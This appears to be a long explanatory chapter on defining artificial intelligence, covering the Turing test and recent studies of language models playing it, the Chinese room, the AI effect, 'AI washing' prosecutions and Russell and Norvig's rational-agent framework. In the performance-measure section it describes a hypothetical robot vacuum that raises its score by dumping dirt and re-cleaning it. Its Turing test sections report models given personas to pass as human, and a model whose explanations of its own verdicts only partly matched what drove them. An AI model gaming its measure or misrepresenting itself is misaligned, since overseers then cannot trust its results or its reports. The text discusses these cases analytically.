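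The idea predates the 1950 paper. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) finds a restricted form of the test, using chess, in Turing's "Intelligent Machinery" (1948). The Encyclopedia traces the idea back to René Descartes, who argued in 1637 that no machine could arrange its words to reply appropriately to whatever anyone said to it. The entry says Descartes was "certainly carrying the day", but it was referring to programs that could not converse as well as a sharp toddler, and chatbots now do what he thought impossible.

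Minsky also used people as the standard but did not require a contest. His best-known definition, from 1968, is that AI is the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The 1956 working definition had already based its standard on what people would say of a human who behaved the same way. Minsky's later wording, which Maloof takes from a 1988 book, refers to things "that people consider to require intelligence". This change from the 1968 wording makes the definition depend on what people believe about a task rather than on whether they need intelligence to do it, which brings back the opinion poll that Turing wanted to avoid.

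### Thinking humanly

Anyone who defines AI by human thinking first needs to know how humans think. Researchers can try to catch their own thoughts as they occur, observe people in experiments or scan their brains. Once they have a precise enough theory, they can write it as a program and compare the program with people.

Newell and Simon judged the General Problem Solver, a program they described in 1961, by how closely it matched human thinking. The program compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. If it could not apply that operation directly, it made doing so a new, smaller goal. Newell and Simon also asked people to think aloud while solving the same kind of logic problem, and compared their steps with the program's. They considered a program a poor theory of human thought if it reached the correct answer by steps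 no person would take.

In the early days of AI, people often argued that an algorithm that performed well must be a good model of human thinking, or that a good model of human thinking must perform well. Neither follows. A program that forgets items from a shopping list exactly as people do may be an excellent psychological model but useless software, and psychologists may learn nothing from a program that beats every human chess player. Cognitive modelling is a productive branch of science, but defining AI that way would exclude most of what AI researchers build. Margaret Boden tried to cover both interests in her 1977 definition, which Rapaport also lists, by describing AI as the use of programs to illuminate intelligence in general and human thought in particular.

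Russell and Norvig put two quite different definitions in this cell. Bellman's examples of activities associated with thinking were decision-making, problem-solving and learning, and a program could automate all of them by methods no human uses. His definition is closer to Minsky's formula. Haugeland wanted a machine with an actual mind, and even a perfect match between a program's steps and a person's would not prove that the program had one.

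### Calculators, lookup tables and the Chinese room

Minsky's definition includes a pocket calculator, just as the 1956 wording included a computer repeating digits. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes a person some intelligence, yet almost nobody counts a calculator as AI. The definition could instead cover only tasks that require intelligence however they are done. That would exclude the calculator, but it would also remove the comparison with people and leave "intelligence" undefined. The 1988 wording can exclude the calculator too, since people no longer consider arithmetic a sign of intelligence, but then a machine can stop being AI because opinions have changed.

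Turing's test handles the calculator better because it covers a wide range of subjects. A calculator could answer the question about the sum but not the one about the sonnet. But covering many subjects does not rule out the opposite problem, that an unintelligent machine might pass.

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. Suppose programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in the machine. When the interrogator types something, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. It would do as well as an intelligent person, but only by looking things up, and Block concluded that all the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

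Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table of conversations would be too large. If each word had only ten sensible continuations, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The machine still refutes the claim that anything with the right behaviour is intelligent whatever goes on inside it, because that claim is about the concept of intelligence, and a possible counterexample is enough to refute it. It matters little for a working definition, since no researcher will ever have to classify such a machine. It is also a poor description of a language model, whose parameters take up vastly less space than the table would, so the model must produce most of its replies by some more compact method.

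In his Chinese room thought experiment, published in 1980, John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out other characters. His answers look to the people outside like a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols by formal rules, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

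The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still understand no Chinese. Critics respond that a second set of beliefs could exist in his head without his knowing. Others suggest connecting the program to cameras and motors, so that its word for "hamburger" is linked in some way to hamburgers. Searle thought this would only supply more symbols. The central disagreement is over whether a person's own sense of understanding settles what a larger process containing that person understands, and neither side has persuaded the other.

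Searle's Chinese room argument matters less for definitions of AI than its fame suggests. Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He accepted "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His argument therefore threatens Haugeland's definition and counts against treating the Turing test as proof of thought. It doesn't affect Minsky's definition, which mentions only what a machine does. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) reply to both philosophers that fluent conversation takes far more competence than the charge of surface mimicry implies. That is a fair point about real chatbots, but Searle had already assumed that the room's answers were perfectly fluent.

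### Language models play the game

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment first released in 2025. An interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses at once, one a person and one a machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online workers, who completed 1,023 games in total.

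The researchers gave some of the language models brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information about the game. They also told others to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, which would be 50 per cent with random guessing.

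| Machine witness | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators did no better than chance against it. Careless interrogators would also produce that result, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators easily identified ELIZA as the machine, which showed that they were paying enough attention to notice a poor imitation. They judged GPT-4.5 with a persona to be the human significantly more often than they judged the real person to be. The fifteen-minute games were a replication with 205 new players, and used GPT-5 because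 OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

The obvious objection is that the models need a persona. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail for the trivial reason that it admits to being an AI. This is persuasive as a defense of the test, but it has a limit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

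It is less clear what the models demonstrated by passing. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games and made small talk in 61 per cent. A gap in a witness's knowledge was one of the better reasons for judging it human. Some players judged ELIZA human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Turing expected a machine's intellectual shortcomings to expose it, but now its knowledge is more likely to. The researchers conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, or more exactly how well it fits the interrogator's expectations of people. On that reading, passing is weak evidence of intelligence, although a machine still needs a good deal of intelligence to sustain a 15-minute unscripted conversation.

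Temtsin and colleagues, in a paper revised in August 2026, dispute that any machine has passed the Turing test. They ran the test in a laboratory with no time limit, and 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the computer. They also ran Turing's original game as a benchmark, and interrogators correctly told the man from the woman in only 16 of 37 games, so the computer failed badly by Turing's own comparison. The researchers suspect that short time limits explain the passes reported elsewhere.

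Their own data do little to support that explanation, because the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. The choice of model and prompt is a likelier cause. GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed, and its prompt required answers in formal language, no longer than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. GPT-4o, a related model, also lost heavily in the San Diego study when it had no persona. The two studies are compatible if they show that some models pass with some prompts. Temtsin and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that Turing did not set a pass mark of 50 per cent.

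ChatGPT 5.2 did better than expected in a later test in Finland. Segersven and Henttonen had expected it to fail in Finnish because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. They had the model write its own persona. In 36 games, the judges ended with 17 correct answers, 16 wrong ones and three that counted as undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine. In 23 rounds the judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right in two of them.

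The Finnish judges relied on a bad clue, so better judges might have succeeded. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of short written answers to questions about stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. People had more trouble recognising GPT-5's answers than GPT-4's. But GPT-5, acting as judge, identified them far better than people did, and a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors was right about 92 per cent of the time. Although the test used single answers rather than conversations, it shows that a machine's text can differ measurably from human text without most people noticing, so a pass depends partly on who is judging. It also matters whether the test uses text or speech. Turing excluded voices, and in *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73 per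 cent of the time.

### The six test cases

Minsky's formula classifies the test cases much as the 1956 working definition did. The exception is the spreadsheet, which probably doesn't count as artificial intelligence under the 1988 wording, because few people now think that fitting a line takes intelligence when a menu command does it.

As a definition, the Turing test would be much stricter. The thermostat, the spreadsheet and the spam filter can't hold a conversation, and the chess program could answer only one of Turing's specimen questions. Nearly everything the field produced before language models would not count as AI. The chatbot's status would depend on its instructions, since the same model, GPT-4.5, passed with a persona and lost most of its games without one. The system that uses tools would gain little from them, because Turing did not let the interrogator demand practical demonstrations.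 Some researchers have proposed a "total" Turing test, which adds video and physical objects, but the ability to send email would not help a system pass it, because the system would have to see and handle objects.

None of the six clearly thinks like a person. The chess program examines far more positions than any player could, and a person who guesses the price of a house does not minimize squared errors. The spam filter is a little closer, since people also look for telltale words, but they don't add up numerical weights. The language models are the hardest to judge. They learned from human writing, so their humanlike output is expected and is weak evidence of how they produce it. Newell and Simon could compare a program's trace with what people said while thinking aloud, but a language model's account of its own reasoning is less reliable than such a trace. When Zhao and colleagues asked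 GPT-5 to explain its verdicts, its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted those verdicts. People were worse at the task, but their explanations fitted their choices better.

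## Why does what counts as artificial intelligence keep changing?

One of the eight definitions that Russell and Norvig sorted comes from a 1991 textbook by Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight, which defines AI as research into getting computers to perform tasks "at which, at the moment, people are better". Under this definition, a task stops counting as AI once computers do it better than people. Writing a chess program was AI in 1990, when the best human players could still beat any computer, but it no longer qualified by the end of the decade, when they couldn't.

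Rich and Knight admitted that their definition was ephemeral, and that it left out problems neither people nor computers could solve well. Daily Philosophy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* adds that people are also better than machines at digestion, and that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would count as AI only in a historical sense. Restricting the definition to mental tasks answers the first objection. The second is a little unfair, because Rich and Knight were defining a study, and researchers prefer unsolved problems. But a field also includes what its members have already learned, and this definition, applied strictly, would exclude methods once they succeeded.

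The definition gives unstable results when used to test whether a system is AI. The thermostat and the spreadsheet fail it, because nobody can hold a room's temperature or fit a line as well as they do. The hand-coded chess program passed until the 1990s. A careful person may judge a single message more accurately than the spam filter but can't sort a million a day, so the filter's status depends on what "better" means. A chatbot would count as AI for some tasks and not for others, and which tasks those are would change with each new release.

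Others had proposed similar definitions earlier. Rapaport lists a suggestion by Bertram Raphael, reported in 1971, that "AI" is a label for whatever problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". In 1983 Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, considered defining AI as getting machines to do what only humans had done before, but withdrew it because the definition would keep shifting. Bundy (1983), in *The Nature of AI*, agreed and described the main part of the field as the investigation of computational techniques with "the potential for exhibiting intelligent behavior". Bundy's definition is stable because a technique keeps that potential after someone has used it successfully, but it depends on the word "intelligent", which he left unexplained.

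### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the history *Machines Who Think* (1979), called the result an odd paradox, in which other fields absorb the programs that work and AI researchers are left with the problems nobody has solved. In a later piece for the website Edge, she argued that the central issue was "the social, not scientific, definition of 'thinking'".

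The best-known version of the idea is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", which writers usually credit to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler says on the *CV* page of his website that this is a misquotation, and that what he said, in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The misquotation is about a field of research and amounts to Raphael's definition, whereas Tesler was talking about the property of intelligence. He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe to be unique, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else, which means no machine could ever meet their standard.

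Turing wrote in 1948 that people feel "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour they can predict and explain. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he expected experts to explain a machine's intelligence away, so he wanted his test to have judges who were not experts on machines.

Character recognition is a standard example of the AI effect. Schank (1991), in *Where's the AI?*, recalled that programs for reading printed letters counted as AI while it was unclear how to make them work, and stopped counting once people could use them. He gave three reasons: people get used to what computers can do, they confuse doing something intelligent with being a model of human intelligence, and most of the work of turning a prototype into a reliable product is ordinary software engineering. His company spent about thirty person-years on ATRANS,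 a program that read banks' messages about international money transfers. Its programmers had to work through many details, such as the abbreviations of bank names, and they too asked where the AI was.

People also stopped calling route-finding AI, with less argument. In the 1960s researchers at the Stanford Research Institute wanted a robot to plan its own path. Their method, called A* ("A star"), keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance remaining, such as a straight line to the destination. If h is never an overestimate, the first complete route to have the lowest f on the list is a shortest one. Packt's *Always one step ahead* describes A* as a novel AI technique in the 1960s and a commonplace graph search algorithm now. Raphael was one of its three inventors,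 and under his definition of AI, their work helped take route-finding out of the field.

Menus may once have counted as artificial intelligence. In a 1994 newsgroup post that Rapaport reproduces, an engineer at Sun Microsystems recalled that people had considered windows, mice and menus an AI technique for getting computers to understand natural language, because a menu lists the words the system understands.

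### Moved goalposts or a fair discovery?

Chess best supports the view that the definition of artificial intelligence changes because people learn something about a task. A task can be good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine, because the two may do it differently. No person can examine 200 million chess positions a second, as IBM's Deep Blue could, so a person who plays well must be relying on something else. Before strong programs existed, it was reasonable to expect that a machine would need it too. According to American Heritage, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people concluded that the game could be reduced to a mass of calculations, and this was true of chess.

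In 1991, when toy shops were selling chess programs, Schank argued that people were right not to call them AI. Researchers had taken up chess in the hope of finding general methods of solving problems, but the programs used brute-force search, and researchers learned nothing from it about how to represent knowledge and apply it in particular situations.

Schank's test was whether a method was likely to "scale up" to harder or more general problems, and he also applied it to programs that nobody had yet celebrated. When he arrived at Yale in 1974, a colleague had a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with ten stored patterns. The program worked, but Schank denied that it was AI because the method would need hundreds of thousands of patterns to cover all of English. He was judging the method rather than the achievement, so he was not changing the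 standard after a program had met it. But his judgement relied on a forecast, and by 1991 he admitted that a program storing every English word had become conceivable.

Arithmetic is better evidence that a task can stop counting as intelligent without anyone discovering how the machine does it or that the task was easier than it looked. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) reports that calculating machines helped to downgrade numerical calculation in intelligence tests, where it had been prominent in the 1930s. The paper argues that people reserve the word "intelligence" for abilities that are both valuable and rare, and a machine that gives everyone an ability makes it common. This doesn't explain every case, because reading printed letters was never rare among educated adults, so character recognition must have lost its status for some other reason.

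The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* defends a more general refusal to call machines intelligent. The essay starts from Ada Lovelace's remark, made about a computer designed in the nineteenth century, that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It takes this to mean that a computer can do only what people know how to instruct it to do, but can do all of it, which explains why computers keep performing feats that look like thinking. This argument can be made about any feat in advance, so it can't be a discovery about chess or any other task. It also fits machine learning badly, since nobody writes instructions for the paragraphs a language model produces.

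One way to tell the two sides apart is to ask what critics said before the machine succeeded. A critic who predicted that chess would require general reasoning, and gave up that belief after seeing Deep Blue, has changed their mind because of evidence, while one who names a new task each time is doing what Tesler complained about. The appeal to discovery is harder to make about language models than about chess programs. It was plausible that a chess program had found a shortcut because it could do nothing else, but a single chatbot can translate, write software and discuss law, so a critic has to find a shortcut that explains all of these.

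Even when the discovery is genuine, it is about intelligence as a property, so it gives no reason to stop calling a chess program an AI system or to deny that its builders were doing AI.

### When researchers avoided the name

Money and reputation have also affected which work people call AI. Funding collapsed in the 1970s after Lighthill's survey in Britain and similar disappointments in the United States, and this period became known as an "AI winter". Funding recovered in the early 1980s, when companies began buying expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists' knowledge. By 1985 the AI market had passed a billion dollars, according to an archived Wikipedia article from 2015. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run McCarthy's programming language, collapsed, and a longer winter began. Schank had run a conference panel on the coming winter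 in 1982.

During these periods many researchers described their work as informatics, machine learning or knowledge-based systems. Wang writes that they identified more with such subfields than with AI, and treated "AI" as a label to add or drop depending on its public image. He says "thinking machine" was taboo for a long time. Researchers who returned to the goal of building one later adopted new names, including "artificial general intelligence", whose meaning has also shifted.

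The alternative names did more than disguise AI. "Machine learning" describes a spam filter more precisely than "AI" does. "Expert systems" even helped to sell AI during the boom. Schank recalled that business people assumed expert systems and AI were the same thing and wanted to see the AI in a product. Developers pointed to the "inference engine", the part that applies the rules, although he thought the real achievement was finding out what the experts knew and representing it.

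The term "artificial intelligence" became popular again after 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *AI as IA* (2025) dates its use as a buzzword slightly earlier, to about 2010, and notes that its meaning has been broadening from a research programme to a set of methods that includes search, optimization and control engineering. *Intelligence is not Artificial* says that no algorithm is called AI when AI is unpopular, and every algorithm is when it is popular. This is an exaggeration, since AI journals and conferences kept their names through both AI winters, but it is nearly true of statistics. For example, a company can now sell the regression in a spreadsheet as machine learning, although the method is more than two centuries old.

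### Claiming AI that isn't there

Some companies go further and advertise AI they do not have, a practice critics call "AI washing". In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first settlements over such claims, with two investment advisers. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, and Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, both without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

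In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when overseas workers were doing it by hand. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, acted against DoNotPay for selling a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the commission finalized its order in February 2025.

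The regulators didn't need to define AI in any of these cases. They compared the companies' specific statements with what the companies did, and a person filling in a checkout form is not AI under any definition. A company that sold a trend line as AI would be harder to prosecute, because ISO and IEC list regression as an AI task.

### Does the word have a definite meaning?

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, November 2026) argues that "AI" does not refer to a single, coherent thing. The paper starts from the growing public opposition to AI. Protesters have carried posters of killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on chatbots' water use, and vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal. The paper is a philosophical argument supported by news reports and other people's studies, and it includes no original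 survey of protesters or measurement of how the public uses the word.

Luccioni and LaCroix distinguish three ways in which the term is indeterminate. Referential indeterminacy means that speakers shift between methods, models, products, infrastructure and imagined future machines without noticing. Conceptual indeterminacy means that nobody has found generally accepted conditions for counting as AI. Ontological indeterminacy means that the things people call AI may have no common nature and be grouped together partly because of history and commercial convention. None of the three logically implies another. The word still carries prestige and suggests autonomy, so they think protests that treat "AI" as a single independent force help the companies that promote it that way.

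Luccioni and LaCroix's best example is a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. He said in 2026 that the world would use much more fossil fuel over the next few years, but that people who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They reply that the systems most useful for climate modelling and materials science are mainly small predictive ones, whereas large language models are driving the construction of data centres. Huang's argument sets the benefits of one technology against the fossil fuel use of another, a mistake that becomes obvious once each is named.

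They go too far when they conclude that AI policy must fail if the term "AI" doesn't pick out a unified class of technologies. Aspirin, insulin and vaccines have no common chemical nature, but regulators license all of them as medicines. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about the word "game". Chess, football and patience have overlapping similarities, like members of a family, but there may be no feature that all games share. Daily Philosophy observes that "theatre" is probably as hard to define as AI, yet people recognise a theatre production when they see one. Even Wang, who wants a sharper definition for research, accepts that the established sciences formed their boundaries gradually.

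A loose term like "AI" works for statements that are true of every system it covers. A rule that banks must tell customers when software has refused them a loan makes sense whether the software is a regression or a language model. The claim that "AI uses too much electricity" may be true of a data centre full of language models, but it is false of a spam filter. Luccioni and LaCroix's advice to name the particular system is sound for arguments about energy or jobs, where the systems differ enormously. It is less clear that the protesters need this advice, since whoever wrote on Mila's walls named data centres. Only a survey could establish what most people who reject "AI" have in mind.

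## What does it mean to define artificial intelligence as agents that perceive and act?

Definitions that compare machines with people go out of date when machines improve, or when people change their minds about which tasks require intelligence. Russell and Norvig, who preferred to judge machines by a standard of rationality rather than by comparison with people, defined artificial intelligence as "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". A percept is an agent's input at a given moment. This definition describes a field of study, so it doesn't imply that every agent is an AI system.

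### One definition, four editions

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their first edition, described an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through "effectors", such as hands or motors. They summed up AI as "the science of agent design". The sentence about percepts and actions is in the preface to the second edition (2003), and Rapaport lists a shorter phrase from the same edition, "the study of rational-agent design". The sentence and the phrase are not equivalent, because a researcher who built agents that acted at random would be studying agents but not designing rational ones.

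The third and fourth editions kept the preface's sentence, though the methods the book described changed. In 2003 Russell and Norvig's list of ways to turn percepts into actions included production systems, collections of if-then rules. By the fourth edition (2021) the list ended with deep learning, and the book gave more space to machine learning than to knowledge that people write out by hand. The definition could stay the same because it does not specify how an agent turns percepts into actions.

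The fourth edition did change the account of what agents are for. Earlier editions assumed that designers would give a system a fixed objective to pursue. Russell and Norvig now allow that a system may be uncertain about what the people it works for want, and must learn this while acting sensibly.

The idea of an agent is much older than the textbook. Aristotle described reasoning that ends in an action: I need a covering, a cloak is a covering, so I make a cloak. In 1955 Minsky sketched a machine that sensed and acted, and control engineers had long designed "controllers", which Russell and Norvig consider the same thing as agents. But most AI researchers worked on separate parts, such as theorem provers and vision systems. In 1983 the AI researcher Jon Doyle predicted that designing rational agents would become the core of the field and that other topics would split off. Russell and Norvig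 credit Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probability with doing the most to turn AI towards agents that weigh uncertain outcomes.

*What is AI?* (2024), which reproduces part of the textbook's opening chapter, says that the rational-agent approach has prevailed for most of the field's history. That is hard to reconcile with the history above and with the third edition, where Russell and Norvig wrote that rationality was of only peripheral interest in AI until the mid-1980s. Both statements can be true if the early programs count as rational agents in hindsight. Russell and Norvig say in the book's preface that they recast early work in present-day terms, so the agent definition is better evidence of how researchers have thought since the 1990s than of how the Dartmouth generation understood its own work.

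### From percepts to actions

Let P be the set of percepts an agent could receive and A the set of actions it could take. A percept sequence is everything the agent has received so far, in order, and P* is the set of all such sequences of any finite length. The agent function assigns an action to each sequence, which Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the textbook, writes as

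f : P* → A

The agent's choice can depend on anything it has perceived, but not on anything it hasn't. An observer could in principle discover f from outside by feeding the agent every possible sequence and recording its actions. If the agent chooses partly at random, the observer would have to repeat each sequence many times to estimate each action's probability.

The agent function is a mathematical object, and the agent program is the code that implements it. The program receives only the latest percept, so it has to store any earlier ones it needs. Different programs can implement the same function, and some functions have no program. Turing proved, for instance, that no algorithm can reliably determine whether any program it is given will eventually stop.

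The program runs on what Russell and Norvig call the architecture, a computing device with sensors and actuators (their later word for effectors). They summarise the relationship as agent = architecture + program. A program that outputs the action "walk" needs an architecture with legs. Engineers also call the arrangement of a neural network its architecture, but in the textbook's scheme that arrangement is part of the program.

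### What makes an agent rational

An agent function describes an agent's behavior, good or bad. To judge that behavior, Russell and Norvig use a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states the environment goes through. Someone outside the agent sets the measure, because some agents could not rate themselves and others would delude themselves, as people do when they decide they never really wanted a prize they failed to win.

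A good performance measure is hard to write. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner scores it by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. In the 2010 version of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig point out that a rational robot could raise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Awarding points for a clean floor removes this incentive, and they generally advise measuring what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. The owner may still have to choose between a robot that does a mediocre job all day and one that cleans energetically and then stops for a long time, since both can have the same average score.

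What is rational for an agent at a given moment depends on four things: the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge of its environment, the actions it can take, and its percept sequence to date. A rational agent picks the action that it can expect to score best, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. If U is the final score, K the built-in knowledge and e the percept sequence, the rational action a* is

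a* = argmax E[U | e, K, a], over all actions a in A

E stands for the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. "Argmax" means the action that makes this average largest, assuming the agent also chooses well at later steps.

A rational agent does not have to be omniscient, because it only has to maximize its expected score. Russell and Norvig imagine someone who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, with no traffic nearby, and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and flattens the pedestrian, but the decision to cross was still rational. A pedestrian with radar for detecting falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational. If rationality required the best outcome in hindsight, nobody could design a rational agent.

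A rational agent seeks out information when doing so improves its expected score. Russell and Norvig call this information gathering. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking has no percept of the approaching lorry, but crossing this way is still irrational because looking first would reduce the risk. Russell and Norvig argue that rationality also requires an agent to learn what it can from its percepts.

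Russell and Norvig say an agent lacks autonomy if it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts. The female sphex wasp, for example, drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, and comes out to pull it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and will repeat this dozens of times without learning that the plan is failing. Russell and Norvig noted in 1995 that "autonomous" has also come to mean something like not being under a person's immediate control. A hand-coded chess program is autonomous in that everyday sense because it can play a whole game unattended, but it has little autonomy in their sense because its programmers supplied the knowledge it plays by.

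Perfect rationality is usually out of reach because working out the best action in a complicated environment takes too much computation. Russell and Norvig treat it as a starting point for analysis. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell describes a more realistic target, which is the best possible program for a particular machine and environment, given that the machine can do only so much computation before the world changes. By this standard, a chess program can be the best its computer could run even though it often misses the best move.

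### A vacuum cleaner with two squares

The textbook's smallest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, with A on the left. It perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. It can move left, move right or suck. Its program is short:

- If the square is dirty, suck.
- Otherwise, if the square is A, move right.
- Otherwise, move left.

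The performance measure awards one point for each clean square after each of 1,000 steps. The agent's built-in knowledge includes the layout but not where the dirt is. Sucking always cleans the agent's current square, and clean squares stay clean. If the agent starts in square A and both squares are dirty, it scores as follows.

| Step | Percept | Action | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, dirty | Suck | 1 |
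| 2 | A, clean | Move right | 1 |
| 3 | B, dirty | Suck | 2 |
| 4 to 1,000 | B, clean and A, clean, in turn | Move left or right | 2 per step |

The total is 1 + 1 + (998 × 2) = 1,998. Even an agent that knew where all the dirt was could not score higher, since it would also have to clean one square, move, and clean the other. The agent scores 1,999 if only the far square is dirty and 2,000 if the far square is clean, and these are also the highest possible scores. The agent is therefore rational no matter how likely each starting position is. Russell and Norvig leave this result as an exercise.

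Now suppose the owner deducts a point for every move. The same program moves 998 times, mostly back and forth across a clean floor, and its score drops to 1,000. An agent that stopped after step 3 would score 1,997. But without a memory, the program cannot determine when to stop, because a clean square B produces the same percept whether or not the agent has already cleaned A.

The same program was rational in one case and not in the other. Under this definition, judging whether a system is rational requires specifying what it is for and where it will operate, as well as inspecting its code.

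### Why not store every answer?

The most direct way to write an agent program would be to store the agent function as a table, with an action for every possible percept sequence. If there are |P| possible percepts and the agent runs for T steps, the table needs

|P| + |P|² + … + |P|^T

entries. For the vacuum cleaner's four percepts and just ten steps, this is 4 + 16 + 64 + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100. For the full 1,000 steps it is about 10^602, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The three-line program gets the same result by ignoring everything except the current percept.

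An exercise from 1995 shows how to shrink a table that lists an agent's action for every percept sequence. A vacuum cleaner on a grid of four squares has three on-off sensors, for bumps, dirt and being at home, so there are eight possible percepts. A table for nine steps would have 153,391,688 entries. If the agent avoids walls and keeps track of its own position, only the dirt sensor matters, and the table shrinks to 1,022 entries. Such simplifications are not enough for realistic tasks. For one hour of video from a self-driving taxi's camera, the number of entries would have more than 200 billion digits.

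Such a table would take too much space to store, no designer would have time to fill it in, and no agent could learn all its entries from experience. Even when a table is small enough to store, the designer has no guidance about which actions to enter. Block's imaginary conversation machine is a table of this kind, but Russell and Norvig took a more practical view of such tables than Block did. The table-driven agent does implement the function they want, and in 1995 they wrote that it is not enough to say that such an agent can't be intelligent. They wanted to understand how an agent that reasons can do better.

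Russell and Norvig described AI's main challenge as getting "rational behavior from a smallish program rather than from a vast table". Their model was the calculation of square roots. Engineers once looked up roots in printed tables, but a calculator now computes them with Newton's method, which starts with a guess z for the root of x and repeatedly replaces it with z − (z² − x)/2z until the error is tiny. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142.

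A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters is still compact compared with a table of replies to every possible input. If the model's vocabulary had 50,000 text fragments, a table covering every input of 1,000 fragments would need about 10^4,699 entries. The agent function defines what a system should do, and most of the work of AI is finding a program compact enough to do it.

### Describing the environment

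Before designing an agent, Russell and Norvig specify its task environment under four headings, abbreviated PEAS: performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. In 1995 they used PAGE, for percepts, actions, goals and environment. Their main example is an automated taxi. They described it then as somewhat beyond existing technology, but automated taxis now carry paying passengers. The taxi's performance measure combines safety, speed, comfort, obedience to traffic law and profit, some of which conflict. Its environment includes roads, pedestrians and stray animals. Its actuators are the steering, accelerator, brakes, horn and a display or voice for talking to passengers, and its sensors include cameras, a speedometer and satellite positioning.

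A screen and keyboard can be an environment too. Russell and Norvig expected some readers to object that such an environment isn't real, and replied that the important difference between environments is their complexity. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the physical world, but it can assume steady lighting and has only two actions, accept and reject. A program that selects news stories online has a much harder task.

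They classify environments by several properties, which largely determine what kind of agent will work.

| Property | Two-square vacuum world | Chess with a clock | Taxi driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent perceive everything relevant? | No | Yes | No |
| Are there other agents? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the current state and the action fix the next state? | Yes | Yes, apart from the opponent's choice | No |
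| Do present actions affect later choices? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the world change while the agent deliberates? | No | Only the clock | Yes |
| Are states and actions separate steps or continuous? | Separate | Separate | Continuous |

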